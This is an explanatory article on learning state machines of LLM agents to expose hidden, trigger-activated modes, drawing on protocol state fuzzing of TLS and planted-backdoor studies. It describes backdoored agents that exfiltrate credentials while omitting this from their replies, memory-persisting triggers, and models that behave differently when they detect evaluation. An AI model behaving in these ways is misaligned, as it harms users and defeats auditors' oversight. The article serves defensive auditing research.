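# Learning state machines of AI agents to find hidden behavioural modes

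## State machines, queries and hidden modes

Active model learning is a way to work out how a piece of software or hardware behaves without looking inside it. It is also called active automata learning or protocol state fuzzing. A learning program sends the system chosen sequences of inputs, records the outputs and builds a state machine, which is a diagram of the conditions the system can be in, with arrows for the inputs that move it from one condition to another. Researchers have used the method on bank cards, old industrial software and implementations of network protocols, where it has exposed flaws that worked like backdoors. A newer idea is to use it on AI agents that run on large language models (LLMs), to look for behaviour that appears only after a particular event.

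Model learning requires little prior knowledge of the system being studied. *Model Learning* (Vaandrager, 2017), a survey of the field, describes how researchers studied the e.dentifier2, a smartcard reader for internet banking. They built a Lego robot to press the keys and had a learning program control it. The program learned a state machine with four states, which revealed a security flaw. For a newer version of the reader, which no longer had the flaw, it learned a machine with three states.

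### Agents, access and triggers

An LLM by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is an LLM together with its prompt, tools and memory, which let it look up an order, write a file or issue a payment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan towards goals, carry out tasks of many steps and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. An audit has to treat the whole agent as one system, because a change in behaviour may come from any part of it, such as the conversation so far, a note saved to memory last week, or a database that one of the tools has altered.

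Auditors from outside the company seldom get to inspect those parts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send queries and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its next words. White-box access covers everything, including the weights (the numbers that training sets). Outsiders often have only black-box access, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even that is at the developer's discretion.

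Much of the appeal of active model learning is that it needs only black-box access, but it needs a lot of it. Charnock and colleagues mention that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such a limit would soon constrain a method that works by sending thousands of queries.

Nearly everything an agent does depends on what came before, and most of this conditional behaviour is intended. For example, a shop's agent should refuse a refund to a stranger and grant one to a customer who has proved their identity. Auditors worry about conditions that are missing from the specification. A trigger is an input, a sequence of inputs or a circumstance that changes how the agent behaves afterwards. A hidden mode is a way of behaving that the agent adopts only after a trigger and that ordinary testing does not reveal.

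Attackers can plant backdoors that make a neural network behave in a specific way when it receives a specific trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which sums up a multi-year programme at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, calls these backdoors trojans and notes that they lie dormant during normal testing. Similar weaknesses can arise without an attacker when a model learns a false shortcut from its training data, such as a fixed association between cows and grass.

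A trigger can also be something other than what a user types. Bengio and colleagues report that some frontier systems can recognise an evaluation and behave differently because of it. The testing organisation Apollo Research saw so much of this in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. This is a particular problem for model learning because a long series of odd, repetitive queries looks like a test. A state machine learned from an agent that recognises tests may describe only how the agent behaves during them.

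An auditor can also learn little about a behaviour's origin from the behaviour itself. Reese and colleagues found it hard to tell a network with a trojan from one that was bad at its task, because both make consistent mistakes. Similarly, a learned state machine can show that an unwanted path exists, but the auditor has to find out by other means whether somebody put it there.

### Mealy machines and the refund agent

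The learner's diagrams are usually Mealy machines. A Mealy machine is a finite state machine that gives an output and moves to a next state for each input it receives (the next state may be the same one). In Vaandrager's definition it has six parts:

- a finite set *I* of inputs and a finite set *O* of outputs;
- a finite set *Q* of states, one of which, *q*₀, is the initial state;
- a transition function δ: *Q* × *I* → *Q*, which gives the next state;
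- an output function λ: *Q* × *I* → *O*, which gives the output.

The machine is deterministic, so the same input in the same state always has the same result. The sets *I* and *O* are the input and output alphabets. Each member is an abstract symbol that stands for a class of real messages. For example, *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) uses a toy version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, with four inputs: hello, key exchange, data and close. A program called an adapter translates between these symbols and the messages that the real system sends and receives.

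To find the outputs for a sequence of inputs, apply the inputs one after another and let each start from the state that the last one led to. Formally, if the sequence consists of an input *i* followed by a remainder σ, then

λ(*q*, *i*σ) = λ(*q*, *i*) · λ(δ(*q*, *i*), σ),

where the dot joins two output sequences. Two machines are equivalent if, from their initial states, they give the same outputs for every possible input sequence. They need not have the same number of states, because an observer never sees the states themselves.

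The refund agent, a small invented example, handles refunds for an online shop. Its input alphabet has three symbols: *r* (ask for a refund), *v* (prove identity) and *s* (ask for the status of an order). Its outputs are "refused", "approved", "verified" and "status". The designers intended it to have two states, U (unverified) and V (verified). Every conversation starts in U. There, *r* gives "refused" and *s* gives "status", and neither changes the state. The input *v* gives "verified" and moves the agent to V, where it approves refunds and stays for the rest of the conversation.

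The agent that the shop actually runs has a trigger. If an unverified customer asks for the status three times in a row, the agent moves to V without verifying them. It has to count these requests, so the single state U becomes three states, for zero, one and two consecutive status requests.

| State | *r* (ask for a refund) | *v* (prove identity) | *s* (ask for status) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U0 (initial) | refused, stay in U0 | verified, go to V | status, go to U1 |
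| U1 | refused, go to U0 | verified, go to V | status, go to U2 |
| U2 | refused, go to U0 | verified, go to V | status, **go to V** |
| V | approved, stay in V | verified, stay in V | status, stay in V |

For the sequence *sssr*, the real agent outputs status, status, status, approved, while the intended machine ends with "refused". A refund request in the middle resets the count, so both output two refusals for *ssrsr*.

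*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) defines two states as apart if some input sequence, called a separating sequence, produces different outputs from them. In the refund agent, *r* separates V from the three U-states. The sequence *sr* separates U2 from U0 and U1, because it ends in an approval only from U2. Separating U0 from U1 takes *ssr*, which ends in "approved" from U1 and in "refused" from U0. All four states are therefore apart, and since no machine that reproduces the agent can merge any two of them, the smallest such machine has exactly four states.

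None of the four states looks suspicious. The U-states respond identically to any single input, and all of them refuse refunds. V is the state the designers wanted, and it behaves as they intended. The fault is the arrow from U2 to V, which creates a second path into V. An auditor who only checks the list of states for a strange one will pass this agent. To catch the fault, the auditor has to ask about paths, such as whether any sequence without *v* can end in an approval. Real software has had similar faults. Vaandrager recounts that a learned state machine of Java's TLS library contained an unexpected second route to the exchange of application data.

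The fault is also easy to miss by chance. No sequence of three or fewer inputs distinguishes the real agent from the intended one. Of the 81 sequences of four inputs, only *sssr* does.

### The learner and the teacher

Edward Moore posed the problem of learning a finite machine from its inputs and outputs in 1956, and proved that in general the effort grows exponentially. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that a polynomial number of queries is enough if the learner, who starts out knowing only the input and output alphabets, gets a certain kind of help from a teacher who knows the machine. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares half a dozen kinds of query, but two are enough for finite machines.

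In an output query, the learner gives an input sequence and the teacher replies with the machine's outputs from its initial state. Older papers use the term "membership query" because Angluin's original algorithm learned sets of words and asked whether a given word belonged to the set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a hypothesis, its current state machine model of the system, and asks whether it is correct. The teacher answers yes or gives a counterexample, which is an input sequence on which the system and the hypothesis produce different outputs.

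The two kinds of query alternate. *LearnLib*, a paper by Frohme, Howar and Steffen on a widely used software library for learning state machines, describes an exploration phase, in which output queries lead to a hypothesis, and a verification phase, in which an equivalence query tests it. If the test finds a counterexample, the learner returns to exploring. The loop takes only a few lines of the library's code and ends when no more counterexamples turn up.

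On the refund agent, the loop could go as follows. The learner tries each input at the start of a conversation and then after a single *r*, *v* or *s*. Only *v* seems to change the agent's behaviour. After *v* the agent approves refunds, while after *r* or *s* it responds just as it did at the start. The learner makes a few more queries, and no input seems to lead out of V. It therefore proposes a machine with two states, which is the machine the designers intended. The teacher rejects this hypothesis and returns the counterexample *sssr*. From this and some further output queries, the learner can work out that U0, U1 and U2 must be different states. Its next hypothesis has four states, and the teacher accepts it. Without *sssr*, the learner would have stopped at the two-state machine and the audit would have found nothing wrong.

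A real agent comes without a teacher, so the auditor has to find substitutes for both kinds of query. The output query is simpler because, as Vaandrager explains, one only has to reset the system to its initial state, send the inputs and record the outputs. For an agent, a reset means a new conversation, an empty memory and tools restored to their original state. The procedure also assumes that the agent always responds to the same inputs in the same way, but LLM agents often do not.

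The equivalence query has no direct substitute, since nobody can ask a running agent whether a diagram of it is right. Auditors approximate the answer with conformance testing. They derive test sequences from the hypothesis, run each one as an output query and treat any mismatch as a counterexample. Kruger and colleagues note that these tests make up most of the interaction with the system. Angluin's result moved Moore's difficulty into the equivalence query, so an auditor who has to answer that query by testing still faces that difficulty.

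Frohme and colleagues point out that a user of LearnLib has to supply only the symbols and a means of access to the system. For a protocol implementation, the standard suggests what the symbols should be. But an agent accepts any text, so the auditor has to decide which few kinds of message to represent as symbols.

### If the search finds nothing

Kruger and colleagues observe that, for any finite set of tests, some machine differs from the hypothesis but gives the same outputs on every test. If the refund agent's trigger were ten status requests in a row instead of three, for example, its smallest machine would have eleven states. An auditor could then run all 59,049 sequences of ten inputs, which also cover every shorter sequence, and see only the intended behaviour, because it takes eleven inputs to reveal the hidden mode.

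An attacker can set a backdoor to activate later in a conversation than an auditor is likely to test. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) presents one for chat models that activates at a chosen turn, whatever the user writes. Test suites can still give a firm guarantee if the auditor assumes a limit on how many states the real system has. It is much less clear how far an auditor can justify that assumption for an LLM agent than for a smartcard reader.

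*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) argues that active learning fails for autonomous agents because nobody can query an agent thousands of times while it works on live systems. This is a serious objection for an agent in production. It matters less if the auditor has a separate copy that can be reset, though each query still takes time and money. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) instead builds its models from recorded runs, and reports a notable gap in research on explicit models of how agents behave. It is still unclear whether a learner that sees only inputs and outputs can find a path like the one from U2 to V in a real agent, and what the auditor learns if it finds none.

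## What learned state machines found in network protocols, and what they missed

The best evidence on what such a learner can find comes from network protocols. In *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (2015), De Ruiter and Poll learned state machines of nine TLS implementations and looked through each machine for paths that should not exist. They found new security flaws in three of the implementations.

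Before a browser and a web server exchange application data over TLS, they go through a handshake. In its simplest form, the client sends a ClientHello message listing the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one and replies with its certificate. The client then sends three messages. ClientKeyExchange carries the material both sides use to compute their keys. ChangeCipherSpec signals that the client will encrypt everything from then on. Finished contains a keyed hash (a kind of checksum) of all the handshake messages so far. The server compares this hash with its own, so the handshake fails if anyone has altered a message in transit.

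De Ruiter and Poll used eight input symbols: these four client messages, an empty certificate, application data with and without content, and a heartbeat request, which normally keeps a connection open. Their adapter had to compute keys, encrypt messages and keep track of the session, so it was close to a complete TLS client, except that it could send messages in any order. They only had to write it once because all nine implementations use the same protocol.

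To test each hypothesis, they generated sequences that are certain to expose an error if the server has at most two more states than the hypothesis. The refund agent has two more states than the learner's first hypothesis, so it falls just within this limit. The counts for some of the servers were as follows.

| Server | States | Queries to build the hypotheses | Test sequences | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
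| RSA BSAFE for Java 6.1.1 | 6 | 392 | 517 | 18 min |
| GnuTLS 3.3.8 | 12 | 1,370 | 5,613 | 45 min |
| GnuTLS 3.3.12 (fixed) | 7 | 456 | 1,347 | 9 min |
| Java's TLS library 1.8.0_25 | 9 | 584 | 2,458 | 41 min |
| Java's TLS library 1.8.0_31 (fixed) | 9 | 584 | 2,176 | 39 min |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1j (without heartbeat) | 11 | 680 | 2,348 | 16 min |
| RSA BSAFE for C 4.0.4 | 9 | 584 | 26,353 | 8 h 16 min |

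RSA BSAFE for C has no more states than Java's library, but learning it took more than ten times as many tests. De Ruiter and Poll reduced the number of tests by never extending a sequence after the server closed the connection, since nothing further could happen. In a trial on GnuTLS with a larger alphabet, this cut the number from 68,578 to 4,126. The method did not help with BSAFE for C, because it leaves the connection open at the end.

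### Three flaws

The state machine learned from GnuTLS 3.3.8 had more states than a TLS server needs, and some of them formed a shadow path. A heartbeat request at any point in the handshake moved the server into a near-copy of its current state. The handshake then continued normally until the client's Finished message, which the server rejected with an internal error. GnuTLS collects the handshake messages in a buffer to hash them at the end, and De Ruiter and Poll found in the code that a heartbeat emptied this buffer.

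The shadow path was a dead end in the learned state machine. But when de Ruiter and Poll made their adapter empty its own buffer at the same moment, the two hashes matched again and the handshake succeeded, leaving everything sent before the heartbeat unprotected. An attacker who managed this could push both sides towards an older version of TLS or a weaker cipher, although the timing would be hard to get right. The developers fixed the bug, and the state machine learned from a later version has no shadow path.

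The flaw in Java's library was the second route to application data that Vaandrager's survey mentions. A client could leave out ChangeCipherSpec and send its Finished message unencrypted. The server accepted this, encrypted its own data from then on, and expected unencrypted data from the client. The applications at both ends would treat the connection as secure, while anyone intercepting the traffic could read and alter what the client sent. The problem was more serious when the library acted as the client. After receiving the server's first reply, it accepted a Finished message at any point in the handshake, which made it possible to skip authenticating the server.

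Oracle, the company behind Java, released a fix in January 2015. The server had nine states before and after the fix, so an auditor who only compared the number of states would have seen no change. The evidence was in the paths through those states, as it was with the refund agent.

In OpenSSL 1.0.1j, an extra ChangeCipherSpec after a correct handshake moved the server into a state where it answered every message with "Bad record MAC", an alert that usually indicates a wrong key. De Ruiter and Poll found that OpenSSL had switched the client's keys to the server's keys, so the same keys now protected both directions. A client that sent another ClientHello and Finished could then exchange data under these keys. The OpenSSL team fixed this too.

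In all three cases, the learned machine showed only that something was odd. Finding out why, and whether an attacker could exploit it, took manual work. The machine for another library, mbed TLS, had several routes to application data that involved empty messages, but de Ruiter and Poll concluded that these did not seem exploitable.

### Accidents and deliberate backdoors

These flaws worked like backdoors, because an unexpected message, or a missing one, changed what the software did afterwards. But the flaws look like programming mistakes, and de Ruiter and Poll treat them that way. They also say their approach would not detect a deliberate backdoor that opens when, for example, a client sends a particular message 100 times. A server that counts to 100 needs about a hundred extra states, and their tests allowed for two extra states.

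They add that their method would have missed Heartbleed, a bug in how OpenSSL handles heartbeat messages, because it is triggered by a malformed heartbeat and their adapter sent only well-formed ones. A learner can find only behaviour triggered by some sequence of messages that its adapter can send.

None of the later studies described here found a deliberate backdoor in software that people were using. Fiterău-Broştean, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Model Learning and Model Checking of SSH Implementations*, examined three servers for SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote computers. The learned state machines had between 29 and 65 states. All three servers met the security requirements the researchers checked, though they broke the SSH standard in several places. Marksteiner, Sjödin and Sirjani (2025), in *Learn, Check, Test*, applied model learning to two Austrian passports and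 a control unit from a car. The passports passed every check. The control unit accepted a wrong key from a user who had already logged in, but the researchers knew of this flaw from earlier work.

The real flaw most like the refund agent's was in a Wi-Fi router. In *The Closer You Look, The More You Learn*, McMahon Stone, Thomas and colleagues (2022) recall an earlier study in which model learning showed that the router could be made to use a weaker cipher after three failed handshake attempts. They point out that tests with de Ruiter and Poll's limit of two would have missed this flaw. So model learning can find behaviour that first appears on the third repetition of an event, if the auditor searches deeply enough.

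McMahon Stone and colleagues built the deliberate backdoors in these studies themselves. The first was in a toy protocol and let a client skip authentication by sending the same opening message about a dozen times. A standard black-box learner was still running after three days. A 2021 preprint of the same paper (McMahon Stone, Thomas and colleagues) reports that the learner found the backdoor after about 360,000 queries but had not finished after a million.

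A more realistic test used a version of OpenSSL with four added lines of code that disabled the check on a client's identity after five unexpected messages. The black-box learner, using an alphabet of 21 symbols, had not found this backdoor after three days and about 100,000 queries. A black-box learner can therefore miss a trigger far shorter than 100 messages when the alphabet is realistically large.

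### Reading the program's memory

McMahon Stone and colleagues built these backdoors to test StateInspector, a tool that reads the program's memory as well as its replies. It needs no source code, but it must run the program under its own control. It first sends the same input sequences several times, takes snapshots of the memory and keeps the locations that always hold the same value after the same inputs, since these may record the program's state. When it is unclear whether a location matters, the tool traces how the program uses the value to see whether it affects a decision that leads to a change of state.

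StateInspector can often recognise a state from the running program's memory, where a black-box learner would have to try many further message sequences. It found the OpenSSL backdoor in under two hours with about 1,200 queries. When the researchers raised the number of trigger messages from five to ten, it needed about 3,200. On BSAFE for C, it finished in six minutes with 128 queries, while the black-box learner sent about 204,000 in three days without finishing.

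The tool also found new flaws in two widely used programs. WolfSSL, another TLS library, accepted messages that it should only send. In one configuration, an attacker could use this to make a WolfSSL client loop forever. IWD, a Wi-Fi program for Linux, accepted a repeat of the last handshake message and reinstalled a key that was already in use. An attacker could use this to replay and decrypt traffic, and possibly to forge it.

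McMahon Stone and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that black-box learning could not have found these flaws. They say a black-box learner does find the IWD flaw if it has a small alphabet and the adapter numbers its messages in a particular way. For WolfSSL, they argue that the black-box learner did not finish within three days. But an unfinished run still produces a hypothesis, which may already contain the suspicious path, just as the learner in the preprint reached the toy backdoor long before it could have finished.

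Much of this may not carry over to agents. An auditor with enough access could compare an agent's saved notes and databases after different conversations. The conversation itself is harder to compare because it changes with every message, and a naive comparison would count each change as a new state. StateInspector had the same problem with programs that count their messages. When McMahon Stone and colleagues turned off the analysis that recognises such counters as irrelevant, nine of their runs never finished. Tracing which parts of a conversation matter to an LLM is much harder than tracing a counter through ordinary code.

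### Servers on the open internet

In most of this work, researchers ran the software themselves and could adjust it when learning failed. In *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025) tried the method on servers that other people ran. They chose 7,337 domains from bug bounty programmes, in which organisations invite outsiders to look for flaws. For each server, they started with a small alphabet of messages for normal handshakes and enlarged it in stages, saving every reply to avoid repeating queries. They learned 1,304 state machines, each with 4 to 39 states. The final alphabets had 40 to 60 symbols.

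Eleven of the domains had a serious flaw, which the researchers traced to Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages traffic to websites. These servers accepted two ClientHello messages in one handshake and let both influence the connection's settings, but left the first out of the hash meant to reveal tampering. An attacker on the network path could therefore send their own ClientHello before the victim's without the victim detecting it.

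Two other domains had padding oracles. Some TLS ciphers pad messages to a fixed block length, and these two servers reacted differently to a forged message depending on whether its padding was valid. An attacker can use this difference to work out the contents of encrypted messages. Maehren and colleagues were the first to find a flaw of this kind with model learning. They could do this because the alphabet included 16 kinds of badly padded message.

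They also included messages that only a server should send, because a 2018 flaw had let a client log in to an SSH server without authentication by sending one. A year earlier, Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues had left such messages out of their SSH alphabet to save time. They had tested different software, but they could not have found the flaw in any server with that alphabet.

Most of Maehren and colleagues' findings were less dramatic. For example, 465 domains ignored messages that they should have rejected, and only two had an improper path that led back into a normal handshake. It was often impossible to tell from outside whether an irregularity was dangerous.

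The failures are at least as relevant to agents as the findings. Of the 7,337 domains, 1,486 did not offer TLS on the usual port. Learning finished on only 1,285 of the other 5,851, or 22%. The remaining 19 machines came from runs that stopped early but had already covered the main attack messages. The researchers stopped nearly all the other runs for exceeding a time limit of 24 hours for the first alphabet and 72 hours for the second. A further 173 domains blocked their connections.

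Inconsistent replies seem to have been the main obstacle. A domain may send visitors to several servers that run different software, and a slow network can make a late reply look like no reply. Whenever a reply contradicted an earlier one, the researchers repeated the query seven times and took the most common answer. The unsuccessful runs had far more contradictions than the successful ones. While learning the first alphabet, the 75th percentile was 798 contradictions for unsuccessful runs and 60 for successful runs.

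### How agents differ from protocols

No study in this section involved an LLM agent, so what follows is inference. Model learning worked on protocols because they have some properties that suit it, most of which agents lack.

A protocol has a short list of message types. Maehren and colleagues used the largest alphabet applied to TLS up to then, and it had only 60 symbols. With an agent, each symbol has to stand for a huge class of messages. If a particular phrase triggers a hidden mode and the adapter never uses that phrase, the learner will miss the mode however many queries it sends. The agent's replies are also harder to classify. A program can read the type of a TLS message directly, but the adapter for an agent has to judge whether a paragraph of text amounts to a refusal.

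Mistakes in the adapter end up in the learned machine. McMahon Stone and colleagues found that the state machines de Ruiter and Poll learned for OpenSSL contained a false error state, because the adapter and the server handled a repeated ClientHello differently. De Ruiter and Poll had noted this mismatch themselves. If such mistakes can happen with a protocol that has a detailed standard, an auditor should expect them with free text. An auditor of agents may also have to write a new adapter for each agent, because agents can differ in their tools and tasks.

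Most protocols can be reset quickly by opening a new connection. De Ruiter and Poll ran about 7,000 sequences on GnuTLS 3.3.8 in 45 minutes, or roughly 0.4 seconds each. Fully resetting an agent is likely to take longer, and the auditor then has to wait for an LLM to write each reply.

The most serious difference is probably that LLM agents vary their answers. Maehren and colleagues failed on most servers even though the server software is mostly deterministic and most of the variation came from the network. An auditor who runs a private copy of an agent can avoid the network problems, but not the variation in the model's answers.

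A TLS server usually closes the connection after an error, so the learner does not have to explore what later messages would do. An agent that refuses a request normally waits for the next one. In this respect it resembles BSAFE for C, which kept the connection open after an error and took eight hours to learn.

It also helps that most protocol implementations retain almost no information about the messages they have received. Those that retained more were harder to learn. OpenSSL, for instance, stored heartbeat requests during the handshake and answered them afterwards. A state machine that reproduces this needs a different state for each possible number of waiting requests, and so infinitely many states. De Ruiter and Poll therefore had to remove heartbeats from the alphabet. An agent normally retains what the user has said, and any of it may affect a later answer. The auditor has to hope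 that a few coarse output symbols, such as "approved" and "refused", hide most of these differences.

Finally, protocols have written standards. The TLS standard leaves enough open that all nine implementations had different state machines, so there is no single correct machine to compare them with. But de Ruiter and Poll could treat every superfluous state or path as suspect, because a security protocol doesn't need any. This rule would be useless for an agent, which is supposed to handle requests nobody planned for. An auditor can still write rules for particular actions that are as clear as those in the TLS standard, such as a ban on refunds without proof of identity.

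## Choosing the triggers to look for and the symbols to send

Before learning starts, the auditor has to decide which symbols the learner may send to the agent. As with Heartbleed in TLS, the learner cannot find a trigger that its adapter never sends, however long it runs, because the agent answers every query as it would without the hidden mode.

In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon describe a backdoor as part of a finite state machine and divide it into four components. The input source is where the triggering value comes from, such as a message or the system clock. The trigger is a condition on that value. The payload takes the system from its normal state to the fourth component, a privileged state, in which somebody can do things they should not be able to do. In the refund agent, the input source is the customer's messages, the trigger is three status requests in a row, the payload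 is the arrow from U2 to V, and the privileged state is V.

The auditor therefore needs input symbols that can satisfy the trigger, output symbols that show what the agent does in the privileged state, and an adapter that controls the input source. For instance, an adapter that only sends chat messages cannot reveal a mode that depends on the date, unless that date falls during the audit.

### What can set off a hidden mode

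| What sets it off | What the alphabet needs | Can a finite alphabet express it? |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase | A symbol with the phrase in one of its wordings | Only if the auditor guesses the phrase |
| A topic or meaning | A symbol for the topic | Yes, if the auditor thinks of the topic |
| An order of events | A symbol for each event | Yes |
| A count | A symbol for the repeated event | Yes, but the search may have to go deep |
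| A date or other circumstance | Symbols that set the circumstance | Yes, for a limited choice of settings |
| Content returned by a tool | Symbols for what the tool returns | As for a phrase or a topic |
| Memory from an earlier session | A symbol that opens a new session and keeps the memory | Yes |
| The model's own earlier answer | Questions that lead to that answer | Only indirectly |
| A secret key | A message that only the key's owner can write | Not in practice |

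Most of the evidence for these triggers comes from researchers who planted backdoors themselves, usually in small open models. Their experiments show that such triggers work, but provide little information about how common they are.

**Phrases and topics.** *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) presents a backdoor for tool-using agents whose trigger is one to five ordinary words from a particular field, such as the names of two video streaming products. When a user's query contains all the trigger words, the agent collects private data from the session and sends it to the attacker. An auditor could pack many words from a field into one message, since the trigger only requires the right ones to be present. But the model may not react to such an odd message as it would to a normal one.

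The auditor also can't limit the search to phrases that are common in the training data. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

A topic is easier to cover, because one symbol can stand for it and many wordings can trigger the behaviour. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, by the security company CrowdStrike, reports a topic effect in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that people were already using. The model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no trigger words, and code with severe vulnerabilities in 27.2% of cases when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

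Nobody has shown that this was deliberate. The Hacker News (2025) reports that CrowdStrike suspected a side effect of training the model to comply with Chinese law. CrowdStrike also stressed that the effect was a shift in the long-term average. A symbol for "mentions Tibet" would express the trigger, but a single query would not reveal its effect, because most of the code has no such flaw with or without the trigger.

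Finite state machines are well suited to triggers that depend on order. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained shopping agents to buy the most expensive item after three cues in the right order. The first cue was a rare word in the user's request, and the other two appeared on web pages the agent visited afterwards. The attack worked nearly every time when all three cues were present and almost never when only some were.

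A learner with a symbol for each cue could find such a chain if the adapter controls the web pages as well as the request. When an expected cue was missing, the agents took a step back and returned to the user's task. If the adapter records this step back as a separate output symbol, the learner may be able to detect from an incomplete chain that the agent's state has changed.

A trigger that counts replies needs no special symbols. In the main experiment of *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, four models behaved normally for eight replies and gave the attacker's response from the ninth reply on, with an average success rate of 98%. A single-symbol alphabet can express this trigger, but a state machine needs at least nine states to reproduce it. Tests that allow for only two extra states would probably miss it. A variant in the same paper also requires a particular word, so the auditor has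 to both guess the word and search deeply enough.

Pallakonda and colleagues trained open models to carry out programming tasks by issuing commands to a computer, with a date as the trigger. If the date in the prompt was in 2026, the agents did the task and also uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. When the models always chose the most likely next word, this happened on at least 99.6% of requests, and no reply mentioned the upload. The original models mentioned the same upload in over 90% of their replies when it was shown among their own actions, so training had taught the agents to leave it out.

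*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the user's location and network address and the language of the request as triggers. An auditor can turn circumstances like these into symbols that fill in fields of the agent's prompt at the start of a run. The auditor still has to choose which values to try, and a field for the city has thousands of possible values, while one for the year has only a few plausible ones.

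Backdoors of this kind sometimes activate without their trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the mix of training examples and found that backdoors were much harder to confine to their trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. Of the 27 models with a working backdoor from such a mix, 20 made the malicious call on more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 5 of 36 when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. An auditor may therefore find a carelessly made hidden mode by chance, without a symbol for its trigger, but a careful attacker can make that unlikely.

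Triggers can also reach an agent through what it reads. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an early example called BadAgent, in which content on a web page made an agent click a malicious element or buy a product the attacker chose. According to *Kerkoporta* (2026), which deals with coding agents, trigger words are more likely to enter through the agent's environment, such as a prompt, a file or a tool's output.

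*BackdoorAgent* (2026) compares three points of attack by how often the trigger persists through an agent's work. With a GPT-based agent, it persisted in 78% of attacks on memory, 60% of attacks on tool use and 44% of attacks on planning. An alphabet of only user messages leaves out memory and tool use, the two routes with the highest rates.

*Stateful Agent Backdoors* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents the backdoors most like the refund agent's, designed as Mealy machines. After the trigger, the agent writes a note to its memory. In a later session with file access, it collects and saves the target data. Once a session has network access, it sends the data out. If the tools it needs are missing, it waits. In tests over five sessions, the four models completed the whole sequence in 72% to 95% of runs on average.

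An alphabet can express the later steps with a symbol that opens a new session but keeps the memory, and with symbols for the tools available in that session. The first step is the obstacle, because Dai and colleagues used a random five-character string as the trigger. Even an auditor who knew that all five characters were lower-case letters would have nearly 12 million strings to try.

Session symbols also make the state machine larger. Maehren and colleagues included a symbol that resets the connection, so the learner could try to resume an earlier TLS session. Most normal states then appeared twice, because a server with a session to resume differs from one without. An agent's memory is likely to enlarge its state machine in the same way.

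*The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) presents a backdoor that activates when the model itself has produced the trigger in an earlier, harmless reply. No input symbol corresponds to this trigger, so the learner can reach it only by sending questions that happen to produce a reply containing it.

Triggers that depend on a secret key are harder to find. One example is the backdoor discovered in 2024 in xz, a compression tool for Linux, which affected a server program for logging in to remote computers. Brechelmacher, Ničković and colleagues explain in *Differential Property Monitoring for Backdoor Detection* that the malicious code checked whether an incoming packet carried the attacker's digital signature and, if it did, executed the commands in the packet. Otherwise the server ran as normal.

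An auditor could define a symbol for "packet with a valid signature", but only the attacker has the key needed to turn it into a real packet. Brechelmacher and colleagues think automated testing is unlikely to find such a backdoor. They propose monitoring the running server instead and raising an alarm if it executes commands before anyone has logged in. This doesn't require the key, but it detects the backdoor only once the attacker uses it.

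An agent's tools are ordinary software and could contain a backdoor like the one in xz. The LLM itself could have a similar backdoor, triggered by a long random phrase that the attacker knows and nobody else can guess.

### From symbols to messages and back

Once the auditor has chosen the symbols, the adapter has to connect them to the agent. Suppose the learner requests the refund agent's outputs for *vsr*, which stands for proving identity, then asking for the status, then asking for a refund. The adapter could proceed as follows.

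1. It resets the agent and opens a conversation as a test customer who has one order in the shop's database.
2. It replaces *v* with a real message, such as "I'm Ana Ruiz, and my postcode is 28013". The details have to match the database, just as an adapter for TLS has to compute valid keys.
3. The agent calls the tool that checks identities. The adapter runs a test copy of the tool, returns the result and records the call.
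4. When the agent has replied, the adapter sorts the reply and the recorded tool calls into one output symbol, here "verified".
5. It sends a message for *s* and then one for *r* in the same conversation, and classifies the results in the same way.
6. It passes the three output symbols to the learner and saves the full transcript.

In this version, tools work normally in the background. To look for triggers in tool results, the auditor has to treat those results as inputs and tool calls as outputs. For example, the agent might respond to a status request with the output "looks up the order". The learner can then choose the next input, such as "the order has shipped" or "the order record contains a strange note".

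Some inputs make no sense at certain moments. For example, a tool cannot return a result before the agent has called it. Maehren and colleagues had a similar problem with attack messages that only work on an encrypted connection. If the learner chose one too early, their adapter returned a special "not allowed" output for that message and the rest of the sequence, without contacting the server. In a trial on OpenSSL with the smallest alphabet, this and similar rules for other pointless messages reduced the number of connections from 140,707 to 2,447.

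Each symbol also needs several wordings. For *s*, the adapter might choose among "Where is my order?", "Has my parcel left yet?" and "Any news on order 4417?". If it always used the first, the learned machine would describe only the agent's reactions to that sentence. Using several lets the auditor check whether they are interchangeable. The adapter has to record which wording it used each time, because the wording may be the reason two runs of the same abstract sequence end differently.

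The output symbols need just as much care. The agents in *SilentCall* described only their legitimate work, so an adapter that read their replies but not their tool calls would have found nothing. For the refund agent, "approved" should mean that the payment tool ran, regardless of the reply. An adapter can also combine the reply and the action in one symbol, such as "says no, pays anyway", to expose an agent that refuses a refund but still issues it.

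An output alphabet can also be too detailed. If the output were the exact text of a reply, hardly any two replies would match, and the learner would find a new state after almost every message.

### Symbols that are too broad or too narrow

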